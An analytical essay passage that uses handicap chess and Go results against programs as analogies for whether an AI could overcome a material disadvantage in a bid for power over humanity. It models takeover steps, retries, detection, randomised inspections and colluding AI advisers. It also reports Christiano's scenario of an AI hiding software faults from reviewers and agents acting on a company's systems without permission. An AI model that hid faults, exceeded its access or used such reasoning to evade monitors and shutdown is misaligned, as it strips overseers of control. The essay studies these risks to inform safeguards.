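The human players in Jerusalem had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela still played at blitz speed and faced up to a dozen of them at once. At rook odds, it played at the level of someone rated 2,321. Against the top-50 grandmasters, mostly with three minutes each plus two seconds a move, its level was 2,909.

The gap is almost 600 points. Those grandmasters, whose ratings averaged 2,714, scored about 25 per cent against Leela. Under the Elo formula, they would be expected to score about 91 per cent against an opponent rated 2,321. This estimate is extrapolated from much weaker players, many of them teenagers who may have been better than their ratings, but it suggests that Leela's success in blitz depends heavily on its opponents having little time.

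Liang's results show the same pattern. He won none of his ten games at 3+2, but won one and drew three of the other four games in his match. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* notes that extra thinking time helps the human much more than the program. Anyone strong enough to beat Leela at knight odds in long games therefore has some "fair time control" at which the two are evenly matched. After the Jerusalem games, the Leela Chess Zero project estimated that in slow games a human needs a rating of about 2,600 to break even with an extra knight, and about 2,400 with an extra rook.

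Stronger players also benefit more from receiving the same handicap. *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to an International Master, about 600 to a good club player and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. A master can keep the extra knight for the whole game, but an eight-year-old soon gives it back by mistake.

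Leela's results in Jerusalem seem to contradict this, because it did better against titled players, relative to their ratings, than against the whole group. But the weaker players more often accepted an early draw by repeating moves, while the stronger ones played on for a win, which gave Leela more chances to beat them.

### How many stones professionals need

Go handicaps are easier to compare because players can convert stones into points. In the July 2026 match between Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, and the Go program KataGo, broadcasters valued Shin's two extra stones at about 18 points. Nordic Go Dojo's *Table*, which uses KataGo's estimates, lists a third stone as adding 13.5 points and nine stones, the traditional maximum, as worth 122.5 in total.

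Before the match, some analysts thought even Shin might need six stones. According to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, he had never beaten a program of similar strength in practice with two stones. He told reporters that three would give him the advantage. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, reports that Shin had five hours per game plus periods of 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns.

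Shin planned to avoid fights and protect his lead. In the first game, KataGo's second move was so unusual that it upset his plan. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin thought the move may have lost the program about a point but made a month of preparation useless. KataGo later won a battle at the bottom of the board, and Shin resigned.

In the second game, Shin played out a known sequence of more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board in about five minutes and left KataGo less room to create complications. He then won a fight in the centre. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* quotes him as saying he would not have started the fight if he had been short of time. He won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

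The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin still would not claim to beat KataGo consistently with two stones. Three games are too few to settle the matter, since a player with only a 30 per cent chance in each game would win at least two of the three about 22 per cent of the time. *Have the new AI-inspired patterns influenced the way handicap games are played?* mentions another professional who lost every three-stone game in a series against KataGo, and Choi Cheolhan, who won a game with two stones.

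Two or three stones is a small handicap for a program that people cannot beat on even terms, which could mean that the best professionals are already fairly close to perfect play. But KataGo may also be far from the best possible handicap player. Shin said that its weakness was being "too perfect", because it didn't take desperate risks even when it was behind. KataGo's main developer agrees that it plays too honestly and takes little account of what people find difficult. In some of its training games, one side got up to eight times as much computation as the other and learned to steer toward positions where the weaker side would make mistakes, but the weaker side was a copy of KataGo, not a person. The developer also puts the gap between KataGo and the very best players at about two stones, but suspects that strong humans would do better than KataGo at giving much weaker players handicaps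 of more than six stones.

Training a chess program for handicap games greatly changed the results. *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* cites a grandmaster who scored 80 per cent with an extra knight against Komodo, an earlier program. Lenderman, with the same advantage, scored 17 per cent against Leela, which had been trained for such games. A sceptic who relied on the Komodo result to choose a safe handicap would have been badly wrong, at least for fast games. There is no comparable test for Go.

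### From games to other contests

Handicap games support the sceptic's claim that enough resources beat any amount of skill. They also support the other side, because they show that people can badly underestimate how much is enough, especially when they have only seen programs that were not trained to play from a worse position. How far these results apply elsewhere depends on several features that board games have and most conflicts don't.

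Under the fixed rules of chess, Leela can't buy back its queen or get help from a spectator, so the handicap covers every difference in what the two sides can use, apart from skill and time. Outside a game, an agent that starts with few resources may be able to acquire more, and its opponents may be able to call for help.

Both players also see the whole board. *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* argues that secrets, betrayal and new technology would favour the more intelligent side in a real conflict. This seems likely where that side keeps the secrets. But an AI that didn't know what its opponents had noticed could walk into a trap.

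Practice also matters. Leela's handicap bots had played more than a million games by December 2025, and losing had no lasting consequences for them. An AI making a bid for power might get only one attempt, in a situation it had never met. Leela's ordinary networks already played superhuman chess but failed when their bishops were missing, so skill in familiar positions doesn't guarantee skill in unfamiliar ones. A more general system might adapt better, but these games don't show whether it would.

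Finally, a chess player who suspects a trap still has to move, whereas people who suspected an AI might be able to switch it off. They might also only need to stop it from winning. In the queen-for-knight contest, players found draws fairly easy to get because Leela usually allowed a repetition when it was still far behind, but they kept playing because a draw would not win them the prize. If a draw had been enough, the humans would probably have needed a smaller handicap, although a program trained to treat draws as losses would have avoided the repetitions.

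## A bid for power over humanity

Unlike a program playing handicap chess, an AI that wanted power over humanity could try to gain money, machines and human helpers along the way, and people could try to take them back.

A bid for power is an AI's attempt to take over decisions that people now make for themselves, in a way they can't reverse. Critics have doubted that an AI could plan far enough ahead, make itself much more intelligent, turn intelligence into power, or manage without the people who run its power stations.

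### Plans that run for years

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in software engineering, hacking and parts of science, but doubt that it will be much better at long-range strategy. They call a goal short-term if others can judge the result, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, on its own merits. Long-term goals, such as raising a company's value over ten years or taking over the world, involve many other agents, and nobody can confidently judge a strategy for reaching them until someone has carried it out.

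They argue that greater intelligence helps less the further ahead one tries to predict. A sophisticated model beats a simple one at forecasting the next few days' weather, but further ahead both do no better than a rule of thumb. They expect the same in business and politics, so an AI would have a larger advantage over humans as an engineer than as a chief executive.

Their main evidence comes from Swedish army entrance tests, which Dal Bó and colleagues matched to men's later occupations.

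| Occupation | Standard deviations above the average score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

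Barak and Edelman reason that if leadership depended mainly on processing information, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent in that ability, about three standard deviations above average. Leaders actually score lower than doctors, though many earn more.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that this was the weakest part of the essay. Leaders also need experience and abilities that the test doesn't measure, and companies don't always choose the best candidate. He thinks the high pay and above-average scores of chief executives suggest, if anything, that intelligence matters in the job. Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, adds that the scores would look the same if companies had to trade off intelligence against other traits, such as charisma.

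A simple model supports these replies. Suppose that success as a chief executive depends equally on twelve unrelated traits, one of which is the ability the test measures. People three standard deviations above average overall would average 3/√12, or about 0.87, standard deviations above the mean on each trait, which is close to the actual test score for heads of large firms. The data are therefore compatible with intelligence mattering as much as any other trait. But someone who was average in the other eleven traits would need a test score more than ten standard deviations above the mean to do as well. No human scores that high, so Swedish records can't show how an AI with such an advantage would perform.

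The table also shows that the heads of larger firms score higher. This doesn't fit Barak and Edelman's argument, because larger firms presumably need more long-range planning that involves more people.

Barak and Edelman also expect long-term planning to be hard to train. If an AI earns a reward only at the end of a 50-step task, and each step has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, it succeeds about once in 200 attempts and has few successes to learn from. When they wrote, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. Developers have since used it to train language models for much longer tasks, but learning from strategies that take years to play out is still difficult for the reason they gave.

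### People with AI advisers

Even an AI that planned better than any person might not plan better than people with AI tools. Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. The chief executive can ask an adviser to explain how a decision would improve something measurable, such as how selling at a loss would increase market share. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, just as undergraduates can now learn the quantum mechanics that physicists took centuries to discover.

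Lee makes a similar point in Understanding AI. A person playing against a chess program can run a copy of it and play the moves it recommends, which gives them about even odds against it. He expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly better than the best humans and its rivals to catch up within months. People could also copy a leading model and give the copy different goals. He therefore asks whether the best AI will be dramatically smarter than "humans advised by the second-best AI".

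Grace agrees that this is the right comparison. An AI agent that made art in 2022 would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in 2022 with AI tools. She expects agents to keep an advantage in brief, fast tasks, where stopping to use a tool wastes time, but the delay hardly matters for a large, one-off decision.

Chess also shows how this arrangement could fail. Teams of people and programs used to beat programs playing alone, but Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, a much stronger program, appeared in 2017. They presume the human partner had become unnecessary. If the same happened in business or defence, people would get the best results by following the AI's advice without understanding it, and could no longer check it independently.

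Christiano's main objection is that the advisers might not be loyal. If people depend on AI to contain other AI, and the same training problems affect all of it, the defenders may join the attackers. Suppose each of three advisers has an 80 per cent chance of noticing a dangerous proposal. All three would miss it less than once in 100 times if their mistakes were independent, but once in five if they all failed on the same proposals.

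He also explains how AI could acquire long-term goals that nobody wanted. Suppose a company trains an AI to write software and rewards it when the software seems to work well in its first hour. The AI might learn to hide faults. If the company finds them a month later and trains the AI not to repeat them, the AI may learn to be honest, or it may learn to hide only those faults that nobody will find within a month. In the second case, training has lengthened the time horizon of the AI's goals. Christiano guessed that if developers kept using roughly the same methods, there was a 40 per cent chance that AI systems tampering with evidence in this way would be a significant problem.

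One reply to Christiano was that a company suffers from the faults its own AI hides, so it has good reason to look for them. He accepted that tampering would probably affect profits, but he thought companies would be tempted to train away the visible failures without fixing the cause. He also considered an AI takeover unlikely, putting the chance at 10 to 20 per cent.

### An AI that improves itself

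A rapid increase in one AI's intelligence could leave human advisers and rival systems behind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes such an increase in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) with the formula

dI/dt = O/R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort spent improving it, and R is how hard the system is to improve. If the AI improves itself, O grows with I, so its intelligence grows exponentially if R stays constant.

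Sebastian Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that R may also grow, because a system would probably make the easiest improvements first. Suppose intelligence (I) starts at 1 and O always equals I. After ten units of time, intelligence reaches about 22,000 if R stays at 1, but only 11 if R also equals I. Nobody has defined units for these quantities or measured them, so we can't use the formula to tell which case is more realistic.

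Benthall then looks at prediction, which he considers essential to intelligence. A system that updates its beliefs on evidence can improve its predictions in four ways.

- It can do the calculation more accurately, but not more than perfectly.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from better assumptions, but it has no intelligent way to choose these before it sees any evidence.
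- It can use better data, which it has to gather from the world.

An AI that could only rewrite its own program would therefore run out of improvements and need more hardware or data. Benthall does not think this rules out an intelligence explosion, but he thinks people worried about AI should pay more attention to who controls data.

Kaj Sotala, responding to similar arguments in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think that people are particularly close to them. The same answer works against Benthall. A program that ran a thousand times slower than its hardware allowed could become a thousand times faster before it reached his limit. AI companies also give their systems new hardware and data, so rewriting their own programs is not the only way those systems can improve.

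Asia Times quotes the AI researcher François Chollet making a similar argument. He compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, which eventually leaves little to improve. He adds that people have not quite reached that point, and that machines have other advantages, such as greater processing speed.

Sotala's discussion of expertise gives a better reason to doubt that an AI could prepare fully for a bid for power. He cites James Shanteau's finding that experienced weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters perform well, while intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and parole officers perform badly. The first group face similar tasks repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. An AI could practise parts of a bid for power this way, such as programming or negotiation, but it could not practise the whole bid.

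### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep power from capable AI systems. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, so their far greater power comes from knowledge and technology.

Grace illustrates this with Alice, a Stone Age genius, and Bob, a present-day American of ordinary intelligence. Fetching water could take Alice a whole day, while Bob can order drinks made on other continents. Grace infers that an AI twice as clever as any person would not have technology twice as good. It could only earn a larger share of what everyone else can buy, and its owners might keep the earnings. She adds that the Manhattan Project needed 100,000 people for several years, even with von Neumann, who was famous for his intelligence, working on it.

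Grace's argument is strongest when applied to a single AI that is slightly better than a person, and weaker when applied to millions of copies working together. A million systems, each as able as a good engineer, would be comparable to a large industry, and Grace says that the total amount of AI labour matters.

Lee argues that a rogue AI would start with a "massive material disadvantage" compared with governments and large companies. In chess, by contrast, both players start with equal pieces, so a small difference in skill can be decisive. The handicap games showed that skill can make up for some missing pieces, but nobody knows how large a real-world disadvantage an AI could overcome.

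To preserve this disadvantage, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend methods that engineers already use. One is the principle of least privilege, which gives a system access only to what it needs for its task. Monitoring can alert people to unusual behaviour, and a circuit breaker can stop a system automatically when it crosses a set limit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to adopt such controls because unreliable AI is bad for business. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo had the best safety record and the most success, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

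The example is encouraging, but a crash is easy to notice and blame on a company. An AI that slowly gathered influence might cause no visible damage until late. In the meantime, companies that gave their AI systems more freedom might gain customers from their competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although armed forces have some of the strongest reasons to give AI power.

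People may give AI the ability to act because this makes it more useful. An assistant that can read email is more useful if it can also send it, and a purchasing system saves more work if it can spend money without asking. Narayanan and Kapoor call it an "ever-present temptation" to let AI complete larger tasks by itself, but they expect the risks to hold companies back. An AI could also control how money is used without owning it, as a fund manager does with clients' money. Clients can dismiss a manager, but only if they discover a problem and have a replacement.

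METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had acted on an outside company's real systems without permission. A list of what an AI is allowed to do can therefore understate what it can do. But the episode does not show that an AI could gain power that people can't take back, which would require much more than breaking into computers.

### Time, materials and electricity

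In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discusses what a very capable AI could do for medicine and other fields. He imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and asks what would still slow them down.

He lists five limits. Experiments and machines take time, useful data may not exist, some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict, people impose laws and resist change, and physical laws can't be broken. More intelligence adds little when one of these is the bottleneck, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots.

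Suppose a project takes ten years, six of them spent thinking and four waiting for experiments. Instant thinking would only cut it to four years. A better scientist could also need fewer experiments. If half were unnecessary, the project would take two years.

Amodei therefore expects AI to find ways around many of the limits over time, for example by inventing faster experiments. He notes that biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. More talented researchers might have realised this sooner.

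His list needs to change before it can apply to a bid for power, because he assumes a well-behaved AI that would respect the law and avoid harming people. A hostile AI might ignore the law, but people would then resist it much harder than they resist a new medicine. It would still have to wait for deliveries, construction and human decisions. Some limits remain no matter how much thinking is done. In *Intelligence saturation*, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording gives the example of a baseball player with an infinitely clever brain, who still could not catch every ball because some are too fast or too far away.

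An AI also depends on people to keep it running. AI Impacts notes that people run the power stations and make the spare parts, and that the specialised chips in data centres last only about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the world's most complicated supply chains. Much of the necessary knowledge is not written down, and engineers pass it on through apprenticeship. An AI that suddenly killed everyone would therefore probably destroy itself too.

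The AI could try to learn all these skills first, but it would have to test them to be sure, and people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture more easily than they would notice it lying. It could also persuade or force the people who have these skills to keep working, but they are spread across many countries and companies.

A commenter on the article objects that it lists difficulties without trying to solve them as an AI would. The AI would need a habitable world for some time, but the article does little to establish how long. Chips that last for years would give it time to find replacements. Experts, including Cotra and Lee, differ widely on how soon AI could manage without human workers.

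This dependence gives an AI that cares about the future a strong reason not to kill everyone at once, but it is a much weaker obstacle to gaining power. Kings depended on farmers for food and still ruled them. People could threaten to stop maintaining the machines, but only if enough of them agreed to do so and could manage without the machines.

### Beating people rather than physics

Many of these limits apply to people too. An AI can't predict the weather a year ahead, but neither can the governments it would have to defeat. Grace points out that competitive tasks leave a lot of room for an advantage, because success depends on being better than an opponent, not on being close to perfect.

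A commenter on Heninger's essay imagines a ruthless genius in sole charge of people with far less mental ability. The genius can't do whatever he likes, but he has little trouble controlling them. The example shows that power over people doesn't require unlimited intelligence. But the genius starts out in charge, with nobody outside watching, and an AI would first have to reach that position.

An AI could also avoid plans that depend on unpredictable events, just as skydivers carry a reserve parachute on every jump. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay adds that an AI would need only one strategy that people couldn't match, so the sceptics have to show that no such strategy exists.

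This puts too much of the burden on the sceptics, because the AI would also have to recognise the right strategy before trying it. If an AI ranked a thousand untested plans by their estimated chance of success, it would probably have overestimated the chances of the plan at the top. Testing the plans would reduce this error but might also alert people.

The concern is that many companies will give capable AI systems money, access and important tasks, and that one or more of these systems will look for robust ways to keep and extend what they have. To succeed, such a system would have to stay ahead of the people and other systems trying to stop it for as long as the attempt took, but it would not need perfect foresight or new physics.

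### Ten steps

A simple calculation shows how much depends on what happens after a mistake. Suppose that a bid for power needs ten steps, and an attempt at any step succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If the AI gets one try at each step, it completes all ten with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If the AI gets up to three tries at each step, it fails a step only when all three go wrong, which happens once in 1,000. The chance of completing all ten steps then rises to 0.999¹⁰, or 99 per cent, even though the AI is no better at foreseeing the result of an attempt than before.

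Now suppose that the AI can try as often as it likes, but each failure has a 50 per cent chance of ending the whole attempt because people notice and shut the AI down. Let p be the chance that a try succeeds and c the chance that a failure ends the attempt. The AI eventually completes a step with probability

s = p / (p + c(1 − p))

For p = 0.9 and c = 0.5, s is about 0.947, and the chance of completing ten steps is about 58 per cent. The table gives the results for other values.

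| Success per try | Every failure ends the attempt | Half of failures do | One in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 14% | 66% |
| 90% | 35% | 58% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

An AI that succeeds in 70 per cent of its attempts and usually survives its failures can be more likely to succeed eventually than one that succeeds in 90 per cent but gets caught half the time it fails. If an AI has a 90 per cent chance of success and no second chances, making failure ten times rarer raises its overall chance to 99 per cent. Making failure ten times less likely to end the bid raises it almost as much. Detection and the chance to retry can therefore matter as much as foresight.

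The model leaves out the possibility that a successful step also exposes the AI. If each successful step has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance of success with three tries falls from 99 to 59 per cent. The model also treats the steps as independent, although an AI that has misunderstood its situation may fail at several of them for the same reason.

Many AI systems might also make separate attempts. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success, 20 independent attempts would have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one success. But people would learn from early failures, so later attempts should be harder.

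### Opponents who respond, randomise and correct

People would react to what they saw during a bid for power. Suppose that if the AI survives its first failure, people become more careful and its chance of success on each later try drops from 90 to 70 per cent. If half of all failures still end the attempt, the AI's overall chance of success falls from 58 to 46 per cent.

An AI that worked 50 times as fast as a person could do almost a year's thinking in the week a government took to decide how to respond. Automatic limits, such as the circuit breakers that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, can stop a system without waiting for a human decision, but only if somebody has foreseen which activity to limit.

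People could also make some choices at random, which would remove part of a better forecaster's advantage. Suppose a forbidden project takes ten days, and inspectors can visit one of five data centres each day. If they follow a habit, an AI that has learned it can always keep the project somewhere else. If they choose by rolling a die each morning, the AI cannot predict their choice, however intelligent it is. Wherever it puts the project, the inspectors have a 1 in 5 chance of finding it each day, and the project has only an 11 per cent chance of surviving all ten days.

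Choosing inspection sites at random only prevents the AI from predicting where inspectors will look. With 50 data centres and one visit a day, the project would still escape detection 82 per cent of the time. The inspectors also have to recognise what they find, and the AI must not control the device that makes the random choice.

Finally, people could undo some of the AI's gains, for example by cancelling its access or recovering money. A simple model is a contest over ten units of some vital resource, in which one unit changes hands each round. The AI loses if it runs out and wins if it gets all ten.

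| AI's chance of winning each round | Starts with 1 unit | Starts with 3 units |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.9% | 4% |
| 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 60% | 34% | 72% |

A modest advantage in each round becomes a large one over the whole contest, which supports the worry about a more capable AI. But the starting position also matters a great deal. If the AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning each round, it is about twice as likely to win the contest when it starts with three units as when it starts with one, so people can protect themselves by being careful about what they hand over at the start.

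Another commenter on Heninger's essay argues that opponents who measure and correct more quickly than a cleverer agent can cancel its influence, unless it can disable them. Quick correction also let the pinball player with flippers manage without a long forecast. Here people have that advantage, but to use it they need accurate information about what the AI has done. If a company lets the same AI do the work, write the tests and summarise the results, its managers may not know that anything needs correcting.
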